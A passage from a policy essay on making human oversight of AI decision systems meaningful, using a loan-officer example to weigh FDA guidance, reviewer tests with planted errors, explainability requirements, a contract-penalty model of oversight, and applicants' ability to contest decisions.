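Lawyers have criticised this exclusion as unclear. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings. Gonzalez and Newberger add in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA issued the first January version without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for such substantial changes.

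Software can make a review possible without anyone carrying it out, which is a more basic weakness for operators. FDA suggests that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a formula sometimes made people worse at correcting its mistakes, which is a reason to test more often.

If the maker of the credit model had to meet this standard, the officer could write: "The system compares your income, debts and repayment record with those of past borrowers. Of every 100 people with a score like yours, 30 failed to repay. The system's maker tested it on very few people with temporary contracts like yours, so it may be less reliable for you. I took that into account, but your missed payment and second loan still worried me."

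Providers will object that anything they show to every loan officer at every client bank will soon leak. That is a good reason not to publish the model's exact weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold test results, which would be of little use to a competitor trying to copy the model. A court or regulator could still examine the weights in confidence, as the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

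### A test before use

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes people who officially supervise a system but cannot in practice judge it independently. It calls for "explicit tests of reviewing power". Asking people whether they feel competent would not be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI system that wrote code. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a fault.

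A bank could test whether officers can predict scores or whether they can spot errors. Spotting errors seems the better test, because being able to predict the apartment-price model did not help people correct it. The bank would have to plant the errors, because if the model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, an officer would need to review about 400 ordinary files, or ten days' work, to come across 20 errors. The planted errors would have to be wrong facts, such as another person's repayment record, because nobody knows in advance which applicants the model has misjudged.

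Suppose a test contains 20 planted errors and the pass mark is 15. An officer who catches 80 per cent of such errors will pass about 80 per cent of the time, while one who catches half will pass 2 per cent of the time. The test must also include files without errors, or an officer could pass by objecting to everything.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such tests and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. An officer who reviews 800 applications a month will see about 40 errors, so if she never overrides the score, she corrects none of them. But an override rate that matches the error rate does not prove she is paying attention. If she overrode 40 scores at random, she would correct only about two of the errors.

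An officer who had passed such a test could write: "I have passed the bank's test for using this system, in which I found 17 of 20 planted mistakes. I found none in your file. I can't tell you why your score was high." The applicant would learn something about the officer but almost nothing about his own case, so a test could only supplement another duty.

The test would also be expensive. If 500 officers each spent one day a year on it, the bank would lose the work of more than two full-time employees, and it would also have to pay people to write the cases. The cost would be much higher if most officers failed. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions even on easy questions, and there is little evidence that training would have prevented this. A bank whose officers couldn't pass would have to stop using the system or take the cheaper option of lowering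 the pass mark.

### No explanation, no use

The strictest rule would forbid the bank to use a system for lending decisions if nobody, including the provider, could adequately explain its outputs. If the bank went back to the small points table described earlier, the officer could write: "You got 40 points for a missed payment in the past year and 25 for your second loan. That makes 65, and we refuse anyone with 60 or more. If only one of these had applied to you, you would have been under the limit." The applicant could see what to change more clearly from this letter than from any of the others.

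The objection to a strict rule, which London raised about medicine, is that people would lose accurate tools. Writing about recruitment, Punzi and colleagues cite studies in which proprietary models outperform open ones, and they consider even open models hard to understand. A strict rule might therefore exclude most recruitment systems built on large language models.

The accuracy lost by banning complex models varies. In the income study with data scientists, the simple model was slightly more accurate than the complex one, so a ban would not have reduced accuracy. If the complex model had been right five percentage points more often than the simple one, a ban would have led to 500 more mistakes in every 10,000 decisions.

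Much also depends on what "adequately" means. A rule that accepted only points tables would be easy to enforce but would exclude some models that people can explain in other ways. For lending, it might be enough for the provider to say which changes would have altered a given output and for whom the same advice holds, as on an Explanation Card. An inspector could pick fifty past applications, ask for these statements, and test them by changing the inputs. Some complex models might pass, and the bank would have to give up only those that failed.

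### What can an inspector observe?

Any of these duties can become mere paperwork if nobody can tell whether people are meeting it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) formally models this problem for human oversight. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, starts from the fact that a system's output doesn't show whether a person is able to override it. A regulator can see that a bank assigned and trained an officer, but not whether she would catch a wrong score.

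The model is about contracts. A provider that claims to have capable people behind its AI system promises to pay its client a penalty if the work fails. The client can collect only if it can prove the failure, so the penalty must be larger than the loss to compensate the client on average. As a multiple of the loss, it must be at least

1 / (p × (1 − s))

where p is the basic chance of proving an error that has occurred, and s is the proportion of that chance that disappears because the checker relies on the same underlying AI model as the system and so shares its mistakes.

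If p is 0.8 and s is zero, the penalty must be 1.25 times the loss. If s rises to 0.4, it must be about 2.1 times the loss, and if p also falls to 0.4, about 4.2 times. But courts limit the size of the contractual penalties they enforce. Bauer assumes a limit of four times the loss in England, based on one line of cases, so the promise with a penalty of about 4.2 times the loss would fail there. On Bauer's reading, American courts enforce only compensation for the loss itself, so no such promise would work there unless proof were certain.

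These results depend on strong assumptions. The provider must be able to afford the penalty, and courts must treat real human oversight as an interest that justifies a larger penalty, but only where such promises could already distinguish real oversight from pretence. Bauer knows of no court that has ruled on this, and chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from data. If the assumptions hold, a market can get stuck with courts enforcing only compensation. When nobody expects courts to enforce large penalties, the promises show nothing about oversight, so courts see no interest to protect.

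Similar arithmetic applies to regulators' fines, which Bauer does not model. Suppose a bank saves €100,000 by letting its officers approve scores without reading the files. If a regulator could prove this one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed €1 million to make the practice unprofitable on average. If better records raised the chance to one in two, a fine of just over €200,000 would be enough.

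Training certificates would hardly raise that chance, because a bank can collect them whether or not its officers read the files. Notes that officers wrote before seeing the score would help more, and so would results from tests with planted errors. Bauer expects the AI Act's rules on keeping logs to make errors easier to prove, but notes that nobody can yet say how much easier.

### Something to contest

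Applicants can observe some things that regulators can't. The man whose loan the officer refused knows his own salary and whether he missed a payment. A duty that operators can only partly meet can therefore still be useful, because even an incomplete or mistaken explanation can give the affected person something to contest. The Austrian phone customer received a false explanation, but it was specific enough for her to show that it contradicted the refusal. Similarly, the lawyers in *Lnu* named the real cases they said they had meant to cite, and the court could see that these had different names and reference numbers and did not support the argument.

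The reply works only if the explanation is specific enough to be proved wrong. An applicant who reads "you missed a payment last year" can disprove it with a bank statement, but he can do nothing with "we considered all relevant factors". He also needs a practical way to complain. The Austrian customer kept going for years, but most people would have given up. A law could make this easier by requiring the bank to decide again whenever an applicant shows that a fact behind the score was wrong.
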